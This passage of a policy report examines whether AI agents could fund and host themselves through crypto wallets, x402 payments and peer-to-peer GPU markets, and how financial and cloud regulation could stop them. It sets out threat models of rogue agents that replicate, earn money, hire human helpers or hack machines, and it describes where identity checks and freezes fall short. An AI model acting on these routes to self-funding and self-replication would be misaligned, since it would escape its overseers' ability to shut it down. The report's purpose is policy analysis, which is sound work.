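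The report gives no separate scores for identity checks, so it doesn't show which checks stopped the agents. A good overall score for obtaining money and computing power is therefore weak evidence that an agent could open an account at a real exchange.

These scores are also more than a year old. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models were well ahead of that trend. Even at the rate estimated in February, task length would have grown about 11-fold between summer 2025 and December 2026. Cybersecurity is only part of what RepliBench tests, but current agents would probably score much higher than 60 per cent.

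Newer tests examine particular links in the chain. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one in which an agent has to keep an AI service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. The test checks whether the agent copies itself in response. It covers whether an agent can stay on hardware, but not whether it can pay for that hardware.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Fable 5 did best at its "high" effort setting, not the maximum, so more thinking did not always improve results. That matters for an agent that has to pay for its own compute. But the simulation does not include the risk that a bank closes the agent's account or a hosting provider cuts off its server.

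In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The incidents concern what models do when they already have access to computers, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an agent could earn money and rent computers.

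In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an analysis of self-replicating rogue AI. METR considered a population of agents that earned money through online fraud, competing with human criminals, and spent it on chips from many sellers. It found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large.

Since then, agents have become much more capable, so the assumption about income is easier to believe. But chips are harder to get. The price of renting an H200, a newer version of the H100, rose 14.7 per cent in one week of November 2026, and rogue agents would have to outbid AI companies for the same hardware. Governments and sellers would probably also tighten their checks once they noticed such a population.

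METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines a different starting point. It is a pilot assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies. An agent that ran unauthorised jobs on its developer's machines would not need money, a wallet or a seller, so none of the controls on exchanges and GPU markets would affect it.

### Agents with wallets

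Giving an agent a wallet is easy, because software can sign with a secret key as well as a person can. Marino and Juels add that an agent without a wallet might learn to use one by itself. They suggest wallets that also require a human's signature, so that a person would have to approve every payment. This does little to control an agent that can create another wallet without that requirement.

People use the term "wallet" loosely. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in AI commerce, uses it to include accounts that a company holds and payment credentials that a person lends to an agent. In both cases, someone can cut off the agent's access, even if it can spend freely until then.

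Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, lists four new payment standards for agents:

- AP2, from Google, provides a way to check that a user authorised an agent's purchase.
- ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy from shops during a chat with an AI assistant.
- MPP, from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, handles payments between machines for services such as running a model.
- x402, from Coinbase, builds payment into an ordinary web request.

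AP2 and ACP generally connect a purchase to a known person, so they could make agents' spending easier to control. The x402 standard is closer to permissionless payment. A typical purchase takes five steps:

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a data file.
2. The website replies with the code 402, which means "payment required", along with a price and an address.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, usually in the stablecoin USDC.
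4. The website, or a company that processes payments for it, checks the signature and sends the payment to the blockchain.
5. The website delivers the file.

The agent needs no account with the seller. The seller can still refuse to serve an address, and Circle can freeze USDC.

Asking a person to approve each payment would defeat the purpose. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* estimates that a manual confirmation costs 3 to 10 cents of the user's time, which is more than many of the payments are worth.

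Estimates of x402's volume vary widely. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted about $2.6 billion in x402-style payments across five blockchains in August 2026. But $2.33 billion was on Arbitrum, and nearly all of that came from one program that moves coins between blockchains. On Ethereum, only 92 of 57,632 payments came from agents. The 9.7 million payments on the Base network had a median of 0.6 cents and looked more like agents buying small services.

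Removing fake trades lowers the total further. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million reported, $3 million visible on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wallets that were paying themselves. a16z crypto invests in crypto companies, so it has little reason to understate the figure. CryptoSlate reports that adjusted volume peaked at $5.15 million in November 2025 and later fell by 77 per cent, which would leave about $1.2 million.

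Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's adjusted total since May 2025 at about $15 million over 109.6 million transactions. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply an average of about 14 cents. The typical payment may well be under a cent, with a few large ones raising the average.

Someone who spent $1 million a month on GPUs through x402 would therefore account for a large part of its genuine volume and would be easy to notice. But a buyer could also pay a GPU owner with an ordinary transfer. The low volume is mainly evidence that agents were not yet buying much with their own wallets.

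Agents also sometimes buy badly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gave agents wallets and had them buy financial data through x402, sometimes from dishonest sellers. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, the agent did so in 52 of 108 cases. These payments are final, so an agent that has to cover its expenses from its earnings can't afford many such mistakes.

### Agents that pay for their own hosting

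*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, argues that a wallet gives an agent automation rather than autonomy, although some projects describe agents with wallets as autonomous. A wallet lets software pay without a person approving each step, which software can also do through a bank. Whoever runs the agent's servers can still shut it down.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. An agent at level 1 depends on a human sponsor for money and accounts. At level 2 it pays its own way but still depends on one host. At level 3 it can copy itself to new hosts, and at level 4 it can also change its methods when conditions change. To reach level 2, an agent has to break even over some period:

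expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

In one of their examples, an agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, or roughly 10 cents a post. They also cite a running cost of about $1 an hour from MiniMax, the developer of a low-cost model. At that rate, running the agent continuously for a week would cost $168, leaving $32 for everything else. Renting three H100s to run the largest Ornith model would cost almost $1,500 a week, more than seven times the agent's income.

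Most agents could not do better-paid work when researchers tested them in 2025. Qu and colleagues cite a test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Newer models would probably do better, but an agent that earns money from online work also depends on a platform to find customers, and the platform can close its account.

In February 2026, a project called Conway released Automaton, a template for agents that have to earn their running costs. Bankless, a crypto publication, explains that the program regularly checks its wallet balance, spends less when the balance is low, and stops when it reaches zero. In its promotional material, the project went much further, claiming to have built the first AI that can earn its own existence, improve itself and replicate without needing a human, according to *Position*, a critical analysis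 by COAI Research.

The agents still relied on one company, Conway. According to an article on the website of the crypto exchange OKX, Automaton's requests to AI models pass through Conway's server, and Conway holds the access keys for those models. Conway could stop every agent that uses the service by switching it off, regardless of what the agents have in their wallets. In Qu and colleagues' terms, this arrangement is level 2 at best.

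There is little evidence that such agents earn enough to cover their costs. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a blog post in the voice of an agent, Tiphis reports running for more than 230 hours, or about ten days, on Conway's service and paying in USDC. That doesn't prove that the agent earned the money it spent. In *The paper got rejected here is what it cost*, also in an agent's voice, samiopenlife puts the cost of publishing 49 essays and submitting one unsuccessful paper at $2,370, and admits that "Someone else funds the API calls".

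Other agents have raised money by issuing memecoins. Qu and colleagues note that most such projects have no other source of income, which makes them vulnerable when a platform changes its rules. This income also depends on people wanting to speculate on an AI agent, and they may lose interest once there are thousands of such agents.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a more independent design, in which agents bid for computing from their own wallets and run inside sealed areas of a processor. This would make it harder for a host to steal an agent's money or secretly change its instructions, but the host could still unplug the machine. Running copies on several hosts would help the agent survive a shutdown, if it could afford them.

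Qu and colleagues acknowledge that fully independent agents don't yet exist. They argue that control by cloud providers and governments affects how common such agents will be but can't rule them out. This seems right, since an agent could be profitable in one narrow line of work. For now, the documented cases are short demonstrations, promotional claims and agents whose bills a human pays.

### Are there easier routes?

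A sceptic could reply that this matters little, because ordinary crime or a willing helper is an easier way to get computing. Someone with a stolen cloud account can charge computing to the owner's payment card. An agent could also break into computers and use them without paying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reports that agents in controlled tests by Palisade Research copied themselves onto computers they had hacked, and that their success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year.

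Using a human helper may be simpler still. A person with a real name and bank account can open a cloud account and let an agent use it. The identity check works as intended, but it identifies the helper. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world. The person who paid for the essay-writing agent was this kind of helper and had no apparent bad intent.

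The objection is persuasive about how an agent could get started, but less so about how it could keep going, because these routes tend to end. The owner of a stolen account eventually sees the bill, and the owner of a hacked machine may notice that it is slow. A helper can lose interest or be arrested. An agent that rents machines with its own money has no victim to report it and doesn't depend on any one person staying involved.

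Crime also often depends on permissionless finance rather than replacing it. A thief can get money through fraud but then has to keep it where no bank can take it back, as the Binance thieves did with bitcoin and ether. A rogue agent that funded itself through fraud would have to do the same.

For most people who want a few GPUs, permissionless channels make little difference. American cloud providers have no general duty to vet customers for AI risks, so a buyer with no record of trouble can usually rent GPUs under their own name. The channels are most useful to buyers whom companies already refuse or who can't give a name, such as a sanctioned group, a customer banned for misuse or an agent with no human sponsor.

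## Regulating permissionless finance

Governments regulate crypto mainly by placing duties on companies that handle it for other people. An exchange or a stablecoin issuer has an office, a bank account and a licence, so a regulator can inspect it, fine it or close it. This works only where such a company exists. When two people pay each other from their own wallets, or trade through a program that nobody controls, lawmakers have to hold someone else responsible or leave the transaction unregulated.

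### The travel rule and what counts as an intermediary

FATF applies its anti-money-laundering standards to businesses that exchange, transfer or hold crypto for customers. In 2019 it extended the travel rule, which banks already followed for wire transfers, to these firms. Suppose Alice sends $2,000 in ether from her account at exchange X to Bob's account at exchange Y.

1. X already knows who Alice is, because it checked her identity when she opened the account.
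2. X asks her for Bob's name and works out which company holds his account.
3. X sends Y both names, both account details, and something that identifies Alice, such as her address or date of birth. This message travels separately from the coins and never appears on the blockchain.
4. Both exchanges screen the names against sanctions lists. Y also checks Bob's name against its own records, and can decline to credit him if it doesn't match.

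FATF lets countries drop the travel rule's verification requirement for transfers below $1,000. In 2025, it counted 99 jurisdictions that had passed the rule into law or were doing so.

If Bob keeps his own keys, there is no exchange Y. X still has to ask Alice who Bob is, but no company at the other end can confirm her answer. If Bob then pays Carol from his wallet to hers, the travel rule doesn't apply. The European Union's version has no minimum amount. It also requires the firm to assess, when a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custody wallet, whether the customer controls that wallet.

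Decentralized exchanges are harder to classify. FATF's 2021 guidance doesn't treat software as a regulated business, but people with "control or sufficient influence" over a service may be running one, even if they call the service decentralized. Signs of control include setting fees, changing the program and profiting from it. A team with an administrator key probably qualifies as a regulated business, but someone who wrote an unalterable Uniswap pool years ago and has no power over it probably doesn't.

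Staff at the SEC, the American securities regulator, published a comparable test in November 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *US Crypto Policy Tracker*, they consider whether a "central party" can, for example, reverse transactions or revoke access. Token holders who only vote generally don't count as a central party, unless they have a separate agreement to act together. It would be interesting to apply the test to Hyperliquid's validators, who closed the JELLY market within a day. The guidance has no legal force and concerns securities law, so it doesn't settle who must check identities.

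The EU's main crypto licensing law, MiCA, doesn't apply to fully decentralized protocols, but DL News' *The Guidance* asks whether any exist. Most services have a website operator, an administrator or a small group of validators, so a strict regulator could hold someone responsible for nearly every service.

Developers can also build the gatekeeper into the program. In September 2026 the SEC gave venues a temporary exemption to trade tokenized American shares through automated market makers, the type of pool that Uniswap uses. According to Latham & Watkins, the conditions include admitting only approved participants and complying with sanctions. Because only approved participants can trade, such a pool is not permissionless, although its pricing is decentralized.

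### FATF's position in 2026

FATF's March 2026 report on stablecoins still focuses on companies. It encourages countries to apply anti-money-laundering duties to stablecoin issuers, intermediaries and custodians, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Financial Action Task Force released report on regulatory recommendations for stablecoins* (2026).

FATF wants stablecoin issuers to do more, but a country can meet its standards without requiring them to. CMS's *FATF* (2026) points out that the standards don't require stablecoin-specific rules beyond those that already cover crypto firms, and that only a limited number of countries have written any.

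### European law and privacy coins

From 10 July 2027, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will prohibit banks, other financial firms and crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts. The ban also covers accounts that let customers disguise transactions, including through "anonymity-enhancing coins". It plainly applies to Monero. Whether it applies to Zcash is less clear, because an exchange could support only Zcash's transparent addresses and argue that its accounts hide nothing. Few exchanges may think that argument is worth the legal risk.

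The regulation doesn't make it illegal to own Monero, or to send it from one private wallet to another. The ban also doesn't cover companies that supply wallet software or devices, as long as they have no control over the coins. Regulated firms can deal with self-custody wallets, but must assess the risk and may have to ask where the money came from or where it is going.

For a European who wants to rent GPUs privately, the ban mostly removes the convenient places to buy and sell Monero. A GPU owner could still accept Monero directly, but would find it harder to exchange for euros.

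### American law

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, is the main American statute on stablecoins. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* explains that the Act treats issuers as financial institutions and requires them to be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law. The freezing that Tether and Circle now do partly by choice becomes a legal duty for licensed issuers. According to Davis Polk's *OCC proposes regulatory framework*, the Act also has provisions for foreign issuers whose tokens trade on American custodial platforms. This matters for Tether, which issues USDT from abroad.

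FinCEN and OFAC, the Treasury agencies responsible for financial crime and sanctions, proposed the detailed rules in April 2026. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the rules would be the first to explicitly require any category of Americans to maintain a sanctions compliance program. Until now, the government has punished violations and let companies decide how to avoid them. Comments closed on 9 June and issuers would get 12 months to prepare after a final rule, so these duties can't apply before mid-2027.

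Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) describes proposed compliance programs that would cover a coin from issuance through later trades between other people. A separate proposal on identity checks would cover only an issuer's direct customers. According to Latham & Watkins, regulators considered extending it to people who use the coin only through its smart contract, but decided against it because issuers have little ability to collect their details. An American issuer would therefore have to be able to freeze coins held by people it isn't required to identify.

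The Act's definition of a digital asset service provider excludes people who only develop blockchain software, run validators or supply trading pools. The Act also exempts direct transfers between individuals.

On 5 October 2026, FinCEN withdrew two proposals that would have gone further, citing the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda (FinCEN, 2026). One would have imposed special requirements on financial firms for transactions involving mixers, services that combine many people's coins to hide who paid whom. Pape (2026) describes this proposal as built to fight ransomware. The other, from 2020, would have made banks and exchanges keep records of customers' transactions above $3,000 with self-custody wallets and report those above $10,000. Ostroff reports that the crypto industry called the wallet proposal unfeasible.

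Market structure, meaning which agency supervises which tokens and exchanges, is still unsettled. The CLARITY Act would settle it, and its Section 604 would keep developers who don't control customers' money from being treated as money transmitters. Police and prosecutors object to that section. Coinspeaker (2026) reports that the White House met the National Sheriffs' Association and two similar groups about it in June.

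The House passed the CLARITY Act by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. The Senate needed 60 votes to take up the bill, but the vote on 15 September 2026 was 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). *Cloture Filed on CLARITY Act Motion to Proceed* (Syracuse, Boehm and colleagues, 2026) lists disputes over developer protection, ethics rules, the commodities provisions and rewards for holding crypto. The bill lapses on 3 January 2027 if the Senate doesn't act. Joseph Chalom, who runs the crypto company Sharplink, expects it to stay stalled until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026).

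| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU travel rule | Crypto firms | In force since December 2024 |
| EU ban on anonymous accounts and privacy coins | Banks and crypto firms | Applies from 10 July 2027 |
| GENIUS Act | Stablecoin issuers | Takes effect on 18 January 2027 |
| American rules on issuers' sanctions programs | Stablecoin issuers | Proposed in April 2026 |
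| American identity checks for stablecoins | Issuers, for direct customers only | Proposed in June 2026 |
| CLARITY Act | Exchanges, brokers, some developers | Passed by the House, stalled in the Senate |
| FinCEN's wallet and mixer proposals | Banks and exchanges | Withdrawn in October 2026 |

The GENIUS Act takes effect 18 months after enactment, or 120 days after the main regulators finish their rules if that is sooner (OCC, 2026). The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued its own final rule on 21 October 2026. Since 120 days from then is 18 February, the 18-month date in January comes first.

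### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum, is the best test so far of whether a government can sanction code. Users put a fixed amount of ether into a shared pool, along with a cryptographic commitment to a secret number. Whoever knows the secret can later withdraw the same amount to a new address, using a zero-knowledge proof like those in Zcash. Anyone can see the deposits and withdrawals, but not which deposit funded which withdrawal. Since 2020 nobody has been able to change or switch off the main pools.

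In August 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash and listed the addresses of its programs. It said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. That $7 billion was nearly all the money that had ever gone through it. The analysis company Elliptic estimated that about $1.5 billion came from crime, so most of the money had no known link to crime.

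Sanctions lists usually name people, companies and their property. This listing made it illegal for Americans to use a program, even to hide a salary or a donation from public view. Circle froze the USDC in the listed addresses, and the code-hosting site GitHub removed the project. The website went offline, but the pools kept working for anyone who could reach them another way.

Several users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that OFAC had exceeded its authority. The court reasoned that unalterable programs are not "property" that OFAC can sanction, because nobody can own something that nobody can control or keep others from using. OFAC lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026). The ruling protects only unalterable programs, which are the type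 that does most to weaken chokepoints. Programs with an administrator key are still open to sanctions, and Congress could also change the statute.

### What the sanctions did to use

The sanctions reduced use at first. Chainalysis found that inflows fell 68 per cent in the 30 days after the designation. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), the economists Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues found a lasting effect on transaction volume and user diversity. But deposits later grew again while the sanctions were still in force. The data company Flipside counted more than $1.8 billion in the first half of 2024, which exceeded the total for all of 2023 and included money from large thefts.

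Law-abiding users probably had the most reason to leave, since thieves were already breaking the law. Their departure hurt the thieves who stayed, because a mixer hides people better when it has many users. The sanctions may therefore have made tracing easier even though they didn't stop the service.

Pressure on Ethereum's validators and the companies that assemble blocks for them had much less effect. Wahrstätter and colleagues found in *Blockchain Censorship* (2023) that 46 per cent of blocks came from participants who left out sanctioned transactions, but the average wait for a Tornado Cash transaction rose only from about 16 seconds to 29.

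### The case against Roman Storm

Prosecutors could still charge the mixer's developers. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions. A Dutch court had convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024.

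The government wants to retry Storm on the two undecided charges, and he has asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him. She heard arguments in April 2026. In August, still without ruling on his request, she moved the retrial from late 2026 to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The conviction alone carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him. If Failla acquits him, prosecutors will have to decide whether to continue a case that senior Justice Department officials have scrutinised, according to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*.

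The dispute is over what Storm did besides write code. Prosecutors argue that he helped run a business, with a website and a network of helpers who processed withdrawals for a fee, and kept it running when he knew thieves were using it. His defenders reply that he never held anyone's coins and could not have stopped a withdrawal. Both accounts can be true, so it matters a great deal whether money transmission requires control over the money. Section 604 of the CLARITY Act would have settled that question for future cases.

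This question does not arise for mixers that hold customers' coins. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

### Four places to put the duty

A government that wanted more control than current law provides could put new duties on issuers, websites, developers and validators, or wallets.

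| Target | What rules could reach | What they would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuers | Most dollars on blockchains, even in private wallets | Bitcoin, ether, and coins such as DAI | A few companies can freeze anyone's savings, sometimes by mistake |
| Websites | Most casual users of decentralized exchanges | Anyone who reaches the same program another way | Users may move to less honest sites |
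| Developers and validators | New software, and transactions on small networks | Unalterable programs that already exist | Programmers may stop publishing lawful software |
| Wallets | In principle, every payment | Software from abroad or already installed | Records of everyone's spending |

Issuers look like the best target for regulation. They already have the technical power to intervene, they can use it within minutes, and their coins make up most of what people spend. Rules for websites take little effort and do some good, because most people use whatever is convenient. But American regulators have been relaxing these rules. Since April 2026, SEC staff have said they won't object if certain trading websites and wallet programs operate without registering as brokers, provided they meet detailed conditions.

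Developers are a poor target for regulators once their program is running and they can't change it. Punishing them could still discourage future projects, but it might also lead other developers to publish anonymously. Validators have significant power on small networks, as the Sui freeze showed, but very little on Ethereum.

Rules for wallets would cover payments that no company handles, but there may be nobody to enforce them against. That is why FinCEN's 2020 proposal put the duty on banks and exchanges that deal with wallets. Three H100s, enough to run a compressed copy of a large open model, cost about $6,500 a month, or $215 a day. Peer-to-peer markets often take payment continuously, so this rent would normally stay below both of the proposal's thresholds. The 10,000 chips for a very large training run cost about $600,000 a day, which is far above both thresholds, but the payments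 would have been reportable only if a bank or exchange was on one side. Nobody would have had to report a payment from the buyer's private wallet to the GPU owner's.

### The AI-safety case for stricter rules

Few people have argued in print that governments should tighten crypto rules to make AI safer. Marino and Juels describe the harms that could follow from giving AI agents crypto, but they mainly call for technical research on safeguards. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers and activity logs for agents, which would help trace what an agent buys but are not financial regulation. The argument for tightening crypto rules therefore has to be assembled from three premises.

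**AI systems will seek money.** This is plausible because, as Marino and Juels point out, money helps with nearly any goal. But there is little evidence that agents seek it unprompted, and most of that evidence is isolated incidents such as the Alibaba mining case. When an agent has a wallet, it is usually because a person set it up. However, the case for regulation doesn't depend entirely on this premise, because people who want to misuse AI also need money.

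**Crypto is the easiest place for AI agents to keep money.** This claim is convincing for an agent without human help, which can use a wallet but has no identity to show a bank. An agent with a willing helper could use the helper's bank account, and money in a bank is more widely accepted than bitcoin and holds its value better. But the helper or the bank can take that money away, so an agent that expected someone to try to shut it down would have a reason to prefer crypto.

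The argument that stricter controls would bind agents has problems. Identity checks at exchanges don't affect an agent that earns and spends coins directly. The planned American checks on stablecoin customers would miss almost every holder, and a freeze depends on someone reporting a problem.

The third premise is more plausible if the aim is to respond to a rogue agent rather than to prevent it from getting money. Once a developer or a government knew an agent's addresses, issuers could freeze its stablecoins within an hour, and exchanges could refuse its bitcoin. The agent would then have to pay with coins that few sellers of computing accept. Governments could prepare with little effort by agreeing on who may report an agent and what evidence an issuer needs.

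The legal basis for such a freeze is not obvious. American sanctions apply to property in which a foreign person or country has an interest, and an agent without a sponsor is not a person. The Tornado Cash ruling suggests courts will hold the government to such definitions. If the agent had stolen the money, prosecutors could use civil forfeiture, a procedure against the property itself that doesn't require them to charge an owner. It is less clear what they could do about money the agent had earned honestly.

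### Objections and replies

Critics of stricter rules worry first about privacy. A rule that links names to wallets would expose far more than a bank record, because anyone who obtained the list could look up each person's payments on the public ledger. Supporters can answer that companies already hold such lists, and that thresholds could limit new lists to large payments. But thresholds that protect ordinary users would also exempt the small payments that keep a few copies of a model running.

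One possible compromise is a credential that proves a wallet's owner is human without revealing which human. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose this for online services in *Personhood Credentials*. It would protect privacy better than an identity check, but an agent could still borrow or buy a credential from someone.

The free-expression objection is that publishing software is a form of speech. Crypto Valley Journal quotes the DeFi Education Fund's warning that Storm's conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. Prosecutors answer that they charged him for running a service, not for publishing code. That distinction is sensible, but they haven't always kept to it carefully. At the April hearing, one of them implied that people whose coins had merely mixed with criminals' coins might be liable too, according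 to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. If developers can't tell what is illegal, the cautious ones will avoid some legal work too.

Stricter rules can also push activity abroad. Trading in privacy coins moved to less regulated exchanges after the delistings, and FATF was concerned enough about offshore crypto firms to publish a separate report on them. Supporters of regulation reply that the offshore market is smaller and more expensive, so regulation still limits anyone who has to move large sums. That argument is fair for a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, but less persuasive for an agent that isn't tied to any country and needs only a few thousand dollars a month.

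Finally, most crypto is easier to trace than cash or even bank money. Investigators can follow bitcoin and stablecoins across borders without asking a bank for records. In the Bitcoin Fog case, the appeals court found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the mixer reliable enough. Rules that drove people from these coins to Monero would make their payments harder to trace. An independent researcher could also monitor a known rogue agent's wallet in real time, but could not do this with a bank account.

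Tracing funds, like freezing them, rarely starts until someone reports a problem. The ledger may show that a wallet paid a GPU owner $215 a day for six months, but not which program ran on the machine, and neither an exchange nor a stablecoin issuer can find that out.

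## Regulating rented and decentralized compute

A provider that rents out a machine can learn more about how a customer uses it than an exchange or stablecoin issuer can. Most proposals for controlling AI through hardware therefore put duties on cloud providers. Governments have adopted few of these proposals, and most of the proposals assume that an identifiable company is responsible for every large group of chips.

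### Four jobs for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to airlines, which governments require to check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to carry some people. They propose four similar jobs:

- Secure the hardware and the models on it. A provider's standard protections usually stop opportunistic thieves, but not hackers who work for a state. This matters for peer-to-peer markets because a thief could run a stolen model there.
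- Keep records of who used how many chips and for how long.
- Verify who the customers are and roughly what they are doing.
- Enforce the rules by cutting off customers who break them.

Providers already do much of this for business reasons. They keep records for billing and close accounts when customers don't pay. Identity checks also look feasible if they apply only to large customers. Singling out one dangerous model among a customer's jobs is much harder, because providers normally don't look at customers' code or data.

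### What a bill reveals

To charge a customer, a provider has to know the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours of use. From these it can estimate how much computing the customer did:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, the chips could do at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, or about 10^25 at 40 per cent utilization. The provider has to assume a utilization rate unless it measures the chips' activity, and the bill doesn't show whether the customer ran one large job or fifty small ones.

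Other data can help identify the type of job. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a submission to the US Commerce Department, lists some of the signs. Training keeps thousands of chips busy at once, and they exchange a lot of data with each other but little with the outside world. A service that answers users' requests sends small amounts of data to many different addresses and is often less busy at night.

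| Data | What it helps to show | Do providers already collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Size of the job, and a first guess at its type | Yes |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Type and size | Yes |
| Activity inside each chip | Type and size, more precisely | Some do |
| Code and training data | What the model is for | No |

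Software can also classify jobs automatically. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software sorted AI jobs among ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. That may be too low for finding rare training runs. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs and only ten were training runs of concern, software with a 5 per cent error rate would flag about 500 harmless jobs along with nine or ten of those runs. Customers who disguised their work would be even harder to catch.

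These signs also fit ordinary training better than distributed training. When one run uses several sites, each site regularly sends data outside, so a rule based on detecting self-contained clusters could miss the run.

### Know-your-customer rules for compute

Egan and Heim (2023) made the original proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They ask the US government to set an adjustable threshold, tell providers what to record and report, build enough expertise to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt similar schemes.

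The submission to the Commerce Department explains how this could work day to day:

1. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours.
2. It sets warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
3. When a customer reaches the threshold, the provider completes an identity check or ends access. The check covers the people who ultimately own the customer, so that a shell company can't hide them.
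4. The provider refuses large amounts of compute to anyone on the government's list of restricted organizations.

Heim and Egan expect the cost of a cloud scheme to be manageable. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it would affect only a few very large developers, whereas the rules that banks and other financial firms must follow affect nearly every customer. Such firms in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022.

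The same high threshold would miss nearly everyone who uses a peer-to-peer market. At $2.50 per chip per hour, a buyer who spent $1 million a month would take more than seven years to reach the first warning. Heim and Egan partly address this by asking providers to report every six months how much compute each region rents. These reports could reveal a suspicious rise in smaller jobs, but they would not identify an individual small buyer.

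### American law on remote access

In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version of these checks. American cloud providers would have had to identify foreign customers and report those who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The AI reporting requirement was based on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The identity checks were also based on an earlier order from 2021, so the revocation didn't automatically end the proposal, but no final rule appears to have followed.

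Export law left another gap. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that since 2009 the US government had treated providing computing power over the internet as outside its export rules. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, not to be confused with the Bank for International Settlements) narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026 with an "interim final" rule, which took effect immediately while the agency collects comments. BIS (2026) says it aims to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

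The rule controls chips according to how their owners will use them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for chips they know will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Overseas data centers that serve companies in these countries must also identify the end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

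"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilization, that many chips could do just under 10^25 FLOP in a year. The rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance work and copy data among themselves as a single system.

Akash's providers probably wouldn't count as linked, because they are separate businesses that don't copy data among themselves. Their combined GPUs would be under the limit anyway. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows and where the customer is based, so it does little to restrict customers who use anonymous wallets and nothing to restrict dangerous projects in friendly countries.

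Two bills would go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access by statute. The House has passed it, but the Senate appears not to have, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Neither bill would require a provider to check every large customer for AI risks.

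### Training thresholds

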